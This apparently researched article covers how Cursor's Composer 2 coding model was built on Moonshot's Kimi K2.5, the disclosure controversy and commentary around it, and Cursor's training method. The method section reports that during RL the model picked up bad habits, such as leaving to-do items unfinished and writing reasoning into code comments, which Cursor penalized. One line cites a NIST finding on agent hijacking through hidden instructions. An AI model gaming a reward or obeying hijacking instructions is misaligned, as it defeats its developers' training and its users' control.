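# Chinese open-weight models as the base of Cursor's Composer 2

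## How Composer 2's Chinese base became known

Composer 2 is an AI model for writing software that the American company Cursor released as its own on 19 March 2026. Within about a day, a developer found, and Cursor confirmed, that the company had built it by training Kimi K2.5 further on programming work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had put Kimi K2.5 online for anyone to download. Commentators, including the Shanghai business news outlet Yicai, concluded that freely downloadable Chinese models now drive AI worldwide, and that the leading edge of the field is moving from training models from scratch to quickly adapting existing ones and turning them into products. How far the case supports these conclusions depends first on what happened and on what exactly Moonshot had given away.

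### The companies

Cursor's main product is a code editor, a modified version of Microsoft's open-source VS Code with added language models that write code and fix bugs. Four MIT classmates, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded the company in 2022, according to Contrary Research. Its legal name is Anysphere. In November 2025, investors including Accel, Coatue, Google and Nvidia put in $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025). Cursor's annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion.

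Cursor has long relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell their own coding tools to the same developers. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor pays for computation that these suppliers can subsidize in their own products. Cursor reportedly estimates that a $200-a-month subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can consume about $5,000 worth of computation. Building its own models offered Cursor a way to avoid this disadvantage, and it had already released Composer 1 in October 2025 and Composer 1.5 in February 2026.

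Moonshot AI is a Chinese startup backed by Alibaba, Tencent and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China). It sells its models under the name Kimi. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, a version with added reasoning in November, and K2.5 on 27 January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*), less than two months before Composer 2. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, and the three-trillion-parameter K3.1 Pro in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

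Fireworks AI, which runs models on its servers for paying customers, was the intermediary between the two. Cursor trained Composer 2 partly by having it attempt a huge number of coding tasks, and each attempt required running the model. Fireworks AI supplied the infrastructure for this, so Cursor did not have to build its own.

### What Moonshot had released

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training from scratch starts with random weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Narrower stages follow: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers,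 and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model or train it further.

Anthropic does not release its models' weights, and OpenAI does not release those of its leading models. Both sell access by the token. K2.5 is an open-weight model because Moonshot published its weights, under a licence that permits commercial use with a condition for very large products. Kimi's launch page and most of the press call it "open-source", but the term fits poorly. Anyone with an ordinary program's source code can rebuild the program, whereas Moonshot released the finished weights and a description of its method without the training data, so outsiders can alter K2.5 but cannot reproduce it. This hardly mattered to Cursor, which wanted a model to modify.

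Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which only 32 billion, about 3 percent, are active for any given token. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design with 384 parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small routing component scores the experts, and the model computes only the eight with the highest scores. An operator must still hold all the parameters in memory, which takes a server with many chips. But the computation per token is that of a far smaller model, so a very large model can be fairly cheap to run.

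Moonshot built K2.5 from an earlier model, Kimi K2, which it had pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text. It took a saved copy of K2's weights from near the end of that run and trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, with extra emphasis on code. It then used progressively longer documents until the model could process 262,144 tokens at once, and finished with supervised fine-tuning and RL. The component that processes images began as SigLIP, an image encoder from Google researchers. Moonshot calls the step from K2 to K2.5 continued pretraining, which means further pretraining of an existing model. Two months later, Cursor used the same term for what it did to K2.5.

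In strict usage, a base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, and Moonshot published K2.5 only in its fully trained form. Cursor and the press use "base model" more loosely, for any trained model from which further training starts, and in that sense K2.5 is the base model of Composer 2.

### The launch of 19 March

Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026), published on launch day, presented Composer 2 as an attempt to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor's short announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, described the model as "frontier-level at coding", meaning at or near the best then available, and listed its prices and its scores on three benchmarks. The table compares those prices with rivals' prices from The Decoder and the price of Composer 1.5 from VentureBeat.

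| Model | Dollars per million input tokens | Dollars per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Composer 2 Fast (the default) | 1.50 | 7.50 |
| Composer 1.5 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), short context | 2.50 | 15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5.00 | 25.00 |

A job that reads a million tokens and writes a hundred thousand would thus cost 75 cents with Composer 2 and $7.50 with Claude Opus 4.6, before any discounts. The tenfold gap applies to the standard version. Cursor made the faster variant the default, and there the same job costs $2.25. Prices per token are also not prices per task, because models differ in how many tokens they spend on the same work. Even the same text makes for different counts: Cursor notes that Anthropic's tokens are about 15 percent smaller, which widens the gap slightly. (The Decoder's summary gives Composer 2's output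 price as $1.50. This is a misprint, and the article's own text and table have $2.50.)

The announcement did not mention Kimi or Moonshot. Cursor credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run, which provides a far stronger base" for RL. A specialist could infer from this that Cursor had started with an existing model, but not whose it was. Other statements that day made the base even harder to identify. On X, Sanger called the release the one-year anniversary of "our large model training efforts" and praised a team of about 40 people. According to The Decoder, Sanger also told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model exclusively on code. At most, that describes Cursor's own share of the training, since the base model was trained on about 30 trillion tokens of general text and images.

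Cursor had said just as little about the base models of the two earlier Composers. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), an analysis from the week of the launch, reports that when someone asked Sasha Rush, Cursor's head of research, whether Composer 1 was a fine-tuned open model, Rush replied that the company's focus was on RL. By late 2025, KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* had reported that two of the most popular American coding assistants relied on Chinese models.

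### A model name in the network traffic

Cursor offered Composer 2 only inside its own products, so outsiders had no weights to examine. They could, however, watch what the editor sent over the network. The fullest press account, in VentureBeat, credits a developer who goes by Fynn on X. Fynn set up a proxy, a program that sits between the editor and the server and records what passes, and sent Cursor's traffic through it. One outgoing request contained the name of the model it was addressed to:

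`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

In the identifier, "anysphere" is Cursor's legal name, "k2p5" is K2.5 with a "p" for the point, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* reads the other two numbers as a date, 17 March, and a training step. "Fast" matches the variant Cursor had made the default.

"So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL," Fynn wrote, and advised Cursor to at least rename the model. The post, which drew 2.6 million views, correctly identified the base but left out the continued pretraining that Cursor had announced. Fynn added that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception and that Composer 2 probably lacked the block because of an oversight. Cursor soon added it. Benzinga's *Cursor Faces Backlash After Revealing Its Coding Model Was Built On Moonshot* dates the post to 19 March, while cozypet's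 *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* dates it to 20 March. VentureBeat's "within hours" of the launch is compatible with both.

The name in the traffic was weak proof by itself, since engineers can leave an old label on a new model. The second piece of evidence came from Yulun Du, who leads pretraining at Moonshot. Du tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. Developers fix the tokenizer before pretraining, and the weights then depend on it, so a model trained from someone else's weights normally keeps their tokenizer. Another company could in principle copy a published tokenizer and train its own weights from scratch, but the matching tokenizer and the name together left little doubt. Du concluded that Composer 2 was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model".

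Du also publicly asked Truell, Cursor's chief executive, why the company was neither respecting the licence nor paying fees. Two other Moonshot employees joined in. According to cozypet, they confirmed the technical connection. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* reports that they confirmed Cursor had no authorization, and deepakness similarly recalls, in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot staff writing that Cursor had not asked them for a licence. All these posts then disappeared.

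By 21 March 2026, the story had spread well beyond programmers. Wallstreetcn's *Cursor's self-developed new model surpasses Opus 4.6* (2026), a Chinese report published that day, described users mocking Composer 2 as a Kimi "shell" and Elon Musk joining in. "Shell" (套壳, taoke) is Chinese industry slang for another company's model released under a new name. Crowdfund Insider reported that Musk's company SpaceX later bought Cursor in a $60 billion all-stock deal that closed on 14 August 2026.

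### The confirmation

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours of Fynn's post. He also said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the base, and that the rest was Cursor's own training. Cursor relied on this argument from then on.

On 20 March, Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison reproduced the same day. Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and praised Cursor's continued pretraining and RL as what the open model ecosystem was for. It added that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

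This contradicted what Moonshot's own staff had written about permission. The simplest explanation is that Cursor had permission through Fireworks and the researchers did not know about it. cozypet also suspects that internal communication had lagged behind. Some users guessed that Cursor had paid for a licence only after the posts went viral, a theory that deepakness recorded at the time without evidence. The identity of the base model was no longer in dispute, but Moonshot's note gave no terms, so it did not show what kind of agreement existed or when it began.

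eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Sanger conceded leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been "a miss". The Decoder quoted him more fully, including a promise to fix this for the next model. Cursor had not named a base for its two earlier releases either, even when asked. As possible motives, VentureBeat pointed to a valuation that rested on Cursor being an AI research company, and to customers who had become wary of Chinese suppliers. The Decoder thought the most likely reason was that naming Kimi meant admitting that Cursor could not build a frontier model alone. Both explanations are inferences, but they fit the pattern of three releases better than the oversight that "a miss" suggests.

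A few days later, the Cursor Research Team (2026) made the full disclosure in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, naming Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The team wrote that Cursor had chosen it based on internal tests of coding ability and of how efficiently the model runs. In the accompanying blog post, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush mentioned "an open base model, Kimi K2.5" in the second sentence and thanked the Kimi team and Fireworks at the end. Cursor also added a mention of the technical report to the original launch announcement, but on 6 April the announcement still did not contain the word "Kimi".

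## What Yicai and other commentators concluded

Yicai covered the case on 23 March 2026, four days after the launch, in a short news item on its English-language site. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv Qian, 2026) was mainly about that week's ranking on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Five of the nine most-used models there were Chinese. Lv cited Cursor near the end as "further evidence of the global influence of Chinese models".

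The conclusion is Lv's own, and Lv quoted no analyst in support of it. Besides the ranking, Lv noted that Chinese open models had the most downloads worldwide in 2025, partly because developers can use them for free and fine-tune them. Joseph Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had told the China Development Forum that this made AI a public good. Alibaba publishes open-weight models itself and has invested in Moonshot, so Tsai had an interest in promoting them. Lv did not mention training from scratch or suggest that adaptation was replacing it. Yicai's March report contains only the claim about Chinese models, and in a mild form, since Chinese and American models can both have global influence. Other commentators strengthened that claim and added the one about adaptation.

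### From influence to "driving" global AI

The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, made a stronger claim. Its article, which ran abroad as The Manila Times' *LLMs continue to drive global AI development* (2026), relied on the OpenRouter ranking and a 22 March interview with Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian argued that the popularity of Chinese open models and the Cursor affair both showed that Chinese models were driving AI development worldwide through "extreme performance with low inference costs" (inference means running a finished model). Tian called their openness "an absolute advantage by the global market's vote". However, the models developers choose at current prices are weak evidence of who sets the direction of AI development.

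The same article quoted Sanger as saying that Cursor had tested many base models and that K2.5 "proved to be the strongest". This is better evidence than the ranking, because Cursor had alternatives and a commercial reason to choose well. But it covers only models whose weights Cursor could obtain, which excludes the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Founder Park, a publication of the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, argued on 23 March that Chinese models had fought their way into Silicon Valley's AI supply chain, with Cursor as one example (*Cursor 套壳、Cloudflare 上架、老黄邀请，中国模型杀进了硅谷的 AI 供应链*, 2026). That same week, the American internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began offering K2.5 to its customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also invited Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, to speak at Nvidia's annual conference.

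Cloudflare had also switched an internal agent that checks code for security flaws from a mid-priced closed model to K2.5. The agent processes more than 7 billion tokens a day, and the switch cut its annual cost of about $2.4 million by 77 percent. Founder Park saw this as confirming investor Chamath Palihapitiya's prediction that open models could cut AI costs by 90 percent. The Cloudflare figure is stronger evidence than the prediction because it comes from a working system, but it covers only one task, and Cloudflare sells access to the model.

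Founder Park concluded that Chinese companies were no longer imitating Silicon Valley's products, and that Silicon Valley was building its core capabilities on Chinese models. Some of its evidence is weak. It called Cursor's choice the best possible endorsement, saying that Cursor was a famously strict buyer that had previously used only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but KrASIA had reported months earlier that Cursor already relied on a Chinese model. Founder Park also wrote that about 25 percent of Composer 2's pretraining came from K2.5, whereas Robinson's figure was a quarter of all the computation behind the final model.

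Elon Musk's comment on Fynn's post, "Yeah, it's Kimi 2.5", served opposite purposes in the Chinese press. The financial newspaper Securities Times, in *“这就是Kimi”!马斯克冲上热搜,两度点赞中国AI公司月之暗面* (2026), counted it as the second time in a week that Musk had praised Moonshot. The first was "Impressive work from Kimi", about a Moonshot research paper. Wallstreetcn counted the same comment as ridicule of Cursor. Taken literally, it only repeats what Fynn had found, and Musk's company xAI was developing competing models. It is therefore no evidence of K2.5's quality. (Sina shows the Securities Times text under 23 July and NetEase shows Founder Park's under 28 September. Both were written in March, so they are not later confirmation of a trend.)

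Deep News' *Silicon Valley Giant Caught Using Chinese AI Model, Musk Exposes the Truth* was harsher. It called the affair "model misappropriation", although Moonshot had described Cursor's access as authorized. It also put Cursor's value at $350 billion, about twelve times the figure from the company's last funding round.

In a speech on 25 March at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, Yang said that open models such as K2.5 were becoming a standard (GMT8 Press, *Kimi Yang Zhilin*, 2026). His reason was that hardware makers often have to run these models to demonstrate improvements. This is plausible, since a chip maker cannot install a closed model on its own test machines, but it applies to any good open-weight model, Chinese or not.

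By late summer, China's state news agency, Xinhua, had also made the claim, with a longer list of cases. In *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, its correspondent Wu Xiaoling (吴晓凌, 2026) described Chinese open-weight models as increasingly part of the global AI industry chain. Wu named Composer 2, its successor Composer 2.5, a model by the American legal AI company Harvey, and software engineering products by the American startup Cognition and the British startup Cosine, all of which started from Kimi models.

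Wu also included Inkling, a model that was not built on Chinese weights. Its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, largely followed the architecture of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. The lab also used K2.5 and other open models to generate examples for the first round of fine-tuning. Wu saw China moving from exporting AI products to exporting the technology behind them.

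The claim has varied in strength over time. In October, Yicai's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) cited an AI investor who expected only a potential shift of market share and future revenue away from closed American models. The headline of People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published on 27 November, credits Chinese models only with powering the open-model part of AI, a much smaller claim than the one in the Global Times.

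### Disclosure and supply risk

The press outside China paid more attention to Cursor's failure to disclose the base model. TechCrunch wrote in the subheading of *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot AI’s Kimi*, published on 22 March, that building on a Chinese model "feels particularly fraught right now". It thus criticised Cursor both for not being open about the base and for using a Chinese one. VentureBeat and The Decoder attributed the silence to Cursor's wish to be seen as an AI lab in its own right. Founder Park translated The Decoder's explanation for its Chinese readers.

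Chinese writers also criticized Cursor's silence. In *套壳中国大模型撑起500亿美元估值*, the programmer and blogger Ruan Yifeng (阮一峰, 2026) argued on 21 March that companies selling AI tools often use the label "self-developed" to support high valuations, and that engineers choosing between such tools should look past it to the licence and the real cost. In the title, Ruan asks whether a shell around a Chinese model can hold up a valuation of $50 billion. That valuation is also awkward for those who read the case as a Chinese triumph, because it is odd for investors to pay so much for the shell if the value lies in the Chinese model.

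The American investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, regarded the choice of K2.5 as practical. Cursor had chosen an eight-week-old Chinese model over an eight-month-old American one. Tunguz saw this as part of a general shortage of recent American open models, and worried that an American company could not easily have done the same with American weights. According to xskill's *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, a Russian summary of the post, he also noted that the American standards agency NIST had found Chinese models 12 times as vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in the material an agent reads take over its actions.

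Founder Park saw an achievement and TechCrunch saw a risk in the same fact, that an important American product depended on a Chinese model. Neither the Chinese nor the American press seriously doubted that K2.5 was good. By November, the risk had become concrete. *吃中国AI的饭还要砸锅 马斯克旗下编程工具Cursor宣布淘汰中国大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技), accused Cursor of eating Chinese AI's food and then smashing the pot, after the company had written to the US Congress about its use of Chinese models. According to the headline, Cursor announced that it would drop those models, but the article itself reports only that Cursor told Congress it intended to look into phasing them out, with no firm date.

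### The claim about adaptation

The second conclusion was that the contest is moving from training models to adapting them. Its clearest early version is a post on X by a user called Atlasis, which the Global Times quoted. Atlasis wrote that the real race was about "who can build the best product on top of someone else's model", not between labs. Tunguz made the related point that open foundations let startups compete with established companies. Cursor had used them for both its editor and its model.

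Later commentators developed the idea using more examples than Composer 2. On 23 July, TMTPost's *模型不再值钱之后，AI编程工具在争什么* ("What AI coding tools compete over once models are no longer worth money") argued that a technical lead in the model is no longer enough to sustain an independent business. In September, Jacob Cooke's opinion piece for Yicai, *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* (2026), treated business announcements such as Harvey's as more revealing than benchmark rankings. This is the closest Yicai came to the second conclusion, five months after its report on Cursor.

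Wu gave a technical reason why adaptation might matter more than before. As AI systems move from answering questions to carrying out whole tasks, they need to learn working procedures, standards of judgment and ways to correct mistakes. Much of this knowledge exists only inside the businesses that do the work, so a company like Harvey can train for it in ways that a general lab cannot. Harvey built about 1,750 simulated legal work environments and trained Kimi K3 in them for about two months. The resulting model, Tenet, fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original K3. The absolute gain may be small, because in Harvey's tests from May most general models had fully completed fewer than a tenth of such tasks.

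### The influence argument

None of these commentators laid out their reasoning step by step. The case for China's role in AI, as Tian, Founder Park and Wu present it, can take this form:

1. Composer 2 rests on Kimi K2.5.
2. Composer 2 is a frontier product.
3. The case is typical of how companies outside China now build AI products.
4. Therefore, Chinese open-weight models drive global AI.

Cursor indisputably started from K2.5's weights. For the argument to work, however, "rests on" has to mean that Composer 2 would have been worse, later or more expensive without K2.5. Kuai Keji asserted this directly, saying that Cursor had contributed its own technology and data but would have spent far more money and time without a Chinese base. Testing this would require knowing how good Composer 2 would have been if Cursor had given the next-best base the same training. Robinson's figure of a quarter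 does not show this, because it measures only a share of the computation.

Establishing the premise about the frontier would require independent tests of Composer 2 against the best models of March 2026, on the same tasks and with comparable harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and files). Tunguz put Composer 2 at "near parity with state-of-the-art", which would be enough if the tests confirmed it. Composer 2 launched to more than a million daily users, but they were already using the editor, so the size of that audience does not establish the premise. Tian's praise for low running costs does not establish it either, since a model somewhat behind the best could also be very good value.

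Whether the case is typical depends on what share of the world's important AI products are built on Chinese weights. Wu's list shows that companies in more than one field and country use Chinese models, but it includes only companies that do, so the share cannot be calculated from it. Published cases may also undercount the practice because companies have reasons not to disclose it, and Composer 2 might not have been on the list without Fynn's interception.

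Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on what "drive" means. Cursor's editor is built on Microsoft's VS Code at least as clearly as Composer 2 is built on K2.5, but few people would conclude that VS Code drives AI. To drive a field, a technology must affect how fast the field advances or in which direction. The Inkling case comes closer to this than Composer 2 does, because a Chinese design shaped how another lab built its own model. Lv's more cautious word, "influence", makes a much weaker claim, which the first premise alone largely supports.

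### The adaptation argument

The argument about method uses the same case but gives more of the credit to Cursor:

1. By adapting an existing model, Cursor reached the frontier quickly and cheaply.
2. Other companies can do the same.
3. Therefore, the contest is moving from training from scratch to adaptation and productization, which means turning a model into something customers use and pay for.

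The more of Composer 2's ability came from K2.5, the stronger the evidence that Chinese models are important, and the weaker the evidence of what adaptation can achieve. Both points can hold if Composer 2 needed both the base model and the further training, but a commentator cannot give full credit to each.

The first premise again requires that Composer 2 reached the frontier. Composer 2 did come out quickly, only 51 days after K2.5. But Cursor had already released two Composers, and Sanger said its large-scale training efforts went back a full year. A company without that experience would probably need longer.

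The word "cheaply" is harder to defend, partly because of Cursor's own account. If only a quarter of the computation went into the base, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base did. The larger Cursor's share, the less it saved by starting from K2.5. Founder Park noted that Composer 2 was cheaper than K2.5, by a sixth at Moonshot's own rates, and attributed this to K2.5's low running costs. But price is weak evidence of what training cost, because a company can sell below cost to win customers. Testing the premise would require comparing Cursor's actual spending with the cost of training a similar model from scratch.

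To repeat what Cursor did, other companies need a good base model, computing power, people who know how to run large-scale RL, and realistic tasks with a reliable way to score the results. Harvey is a promising example because it works in a different field and built its own tasks. The trend would last only if someone keeps publishing strong weights under usable licences and governments let companies use them. Cursor's message to Congress shows that governments may not.

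The conclusion can be read as a claim about business or about technology. TMTPost makes the business claim that a better model no longer guarantees profits, so companies compete on products. This could be true even if the most capable models still came from labs that train their own from scratch. The claim that the technical frontier has shifted is stronger. It would require adapted models to match those labs' best models repeatedly, including after each new release. It would also require a steady supply of new base models, which somebody has to train from scratch.

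## How Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2

Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining, mostly on code, and then trained it with RL on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes both stages. Federico Cassano, who led the research, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI added details in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

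Composer 1 had relied on RL alone. Cassano explained that Cursor added continued pretraining because it teaches a model programming libraries and common patterns. It does not teach the model to tell correct code from incorrect code, because the model learns to predict both. RL then teaches it to write code that works and to use Cursor's tools.

### Continued pretraining

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how far off these predictions are by averaging −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, and one given 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

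Cursor trained the model mostly on code, with some web pages, and Cassano called the amount "almost pre-training scale". Cursor hasn't published the number of tokens or their sources. It used most of this stage's computation on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Longer sequences take more computation per token because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. A shorter phase at 256,000 tokens followed. K2.5 could already handle that length, so this phase presumably preserved that ability, which so much training on shorter sequences might have weakened. Cursor finished with a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks.

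During this stage, Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model can check several predictions at once, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. These layers make Composer 2 faster without making it more capable.

Cursor tracked progress by measuring the loss on its own private code, which other companies could not have used for training. The loss fell steadily, although each further gain took more training. A lower loss helps Cursor only if it leads to a better agent after RL, so the team tested this on a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters. They made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. The versions with lower loss before RL had higher rewards after a fixed number of RL steps.

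Three versions of one model are weak evidence about another model more than thirty times as large. They also don't show whether the better-prepared versions would have stayed ahead in a longer RL run. Outside research provides some of the missing evidence. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which reports controlled experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, found that an intermediate training stage followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on hard, unfamiliar problems, using the same amount of compute. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model that had gone through such a stage started RL two points ahead on a test of fixing real software bugs and kept its lead, but the comparison covered only 20 steps.

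*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that some models with a lower pretraining loss did worse after fine-tuning than models with a higher one. Cursor's order of stages still has good support, but the loss is only a rough guide to how good the final agent will be.

### Learning from several attempts

In RL, the model receives a request like one a developer might type, along with the relevant code. It reads and edits files, searches the code and runs commands until it treats the task as finished. Engineers call this session a rollout, and according to Dzhulgakov, it might take 50 turns and last five to ten minutes or longer. At the end, the rollout receives a numerical reward.

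Cursor used the same harness for these sessions as for its customers, so the model practised with the tools it would later have. (Cursor kept the harness when it became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) The mix of tasks reflected developers' most common requests. Later in training, Cursor favoured harder tasks, judging difficulty by how many turns and how much thinking they had taken.

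The model attempts each task several times. Dzhulgakov mentioned 16 or 128 attempts as examples, and Cursor has not published its own number. Several attempts are necessary because a single reward is hard to interpret. A reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. The mean reward across the attempts shows how well the model currently does on that task. The algorithm subtracts this mean from each attempt's reward to get the attempt's advantage. It then makes the tokens the model produced in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

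A widely used method of this kind, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards are spread out:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation. To see why, suppose four attempts all solve a task, but one scores 0.98 instead of 1 because it was slightly clumsy. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087. The table compares this group with one in which the fourth attempt fails completely.

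| Rewards | Reward minus mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | +0.005 (three times), −0.015 | +0.58 (three times), −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.25 (three times), −0.75 | +0.58 (three times), −1.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between the best and worst attempts about 2.3 in both groups. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which makes both gaps 2.0.) The model would then learn to avoid a slightly clumsy solution as strongly as a wrong one. Without the division, the gap remains 0.02 in the first group and 1 in the second.

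Cursor took this change from Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their own objection was that the division gives extra weight to tasks the model almost always or almost never solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the tasks the model solves about half the time, which are the most informative, then count for too little.

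GRPO also divides by the length of each attempt, which Liu and colleagues criticized as well. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is then penalized only a tenth as much per token as an equally bad one of 1,000, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by writing more. When they removed both divisions, wrong answers stopped growing longer during training, and the model reasoned as well as before. Their experiments were on mathematics, but the arithmetic is the same for code. Cursor dropped the division by length too.

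Cursor penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. The penalty depends on r, the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions give to the same output. Many programs estimate the drift as (r − 1) − ln r, which works well while r stays close to 1. But a single output with r = 1,000 adds 992 to this estimate and can outweigh all the others. Cursor instead uses the simpler −ln r, which is about −7 for the same output.

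### What the reward contains

Cursor has kept much of the reward secret, and Cassano would not discuss it with Sequoia Capital. According to the technical report, the reward reflects whether the code is correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. Cursor also rewards good coding style and communication, and penalizes misuse of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It added some of these rewards during training, when it noticed bad habits. At one stage, the model wrote long trains of thought in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal.

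Cursor has published the formula for one part of the reward. This is a penalty for effort, which it subtracts from the rest:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, while k and q determine the shape of the curve. Cursor has not published the weights or its values for k and q. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The penalty is 2 for a short attempt with x = 3 and 18 for a long one with x = 99. In the long attempt, x is 33 times as large, but the penalty is only nine times as large.

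The penalty for one further unit of effort is roughly (1 + kx)^(−q), which is 0.5 at x = 3 and 0.1 at x = 99, so extra work is penalized five times as heavily in the short attempt. This suits how people use a coding assistant, because someone who wants a variable renamed notices every additional step, while someone who wants a major rewrite mainly cares that it works. Cursor reports that the model learned to save effort, for example by making several tool calls at once.

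The penalty makes the group of 1, 1, 1 and 0.98 realistic. When every attempt solves the task, the rewards may differ only because of small differences in effort, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn those differences into strong signals.

### Summaries for long tasks

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. For Composer 2, Cassano put the limit at 200,000, which a long coding session can exceed. Cursor addresses this with self-summarization, which Cassano and Rush describe in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When a session reaches a set length, the harness inserts a request to summarize it. The model thinks about what to keep, then writes the summary. It continues from that summary and a few notes, such as its plan and the remaining tasks, and repeats the process whenever it reaches the set length again.

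Other coding agents also shorten long sessions, usually by following written instructions about what to put in a summary. Cursor instead made the summaries part of RL training. A rollout can contain several summaries, and the final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out an error message that the model needs later, the rollout is more likely to fail, and training makes such summaries less likely.

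Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with summaries written to a careful set of instructions, on hard tasks with limits of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. The trained summaries halved the error that shortening causes and averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the others averaged more than 5,000. Cursor wrote both the benchmark and the instructions, so another company might find a smaller difference.

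In one test, an early version of Composer 2 had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. It succeeded after 170 turns, summarizing more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000 along the way. One summary that Cursor published mostly lists files changed and errors fixed, and also records that no picture had appeared yet.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new solutions or only makes it choose more reliably among those it could already find. One test is best-of-K, the best result from K attempts at the same task. If RL only improves reliability, the average result should rise while best-of-K stays about the same. Both rose during Composer 2's training, which Rush took as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths.

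That conclusion requires a large K, the number of attempts per task. If a model solves a task in 1 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 8 percent. If RL raises the success rate to 20 percent by making the same solution more common, that chance rises to 83 percent, even though the model has learned no new solution. Cursor's result could therefore mean that RL taught the model new solutions or that it made rare existing ones more common.

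In either case, RL depends heavily on the base model. Liu and colleagues point out that RL cannot improve a model that never reaches a correct answer, because there is no reward to learn from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that a model's success rate over several attempts before RL helps to predict whether RL will work. A strong base therefore saved Cursor computation and also gave RL enough successful attempts to build on.

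### Running training and rollouts together

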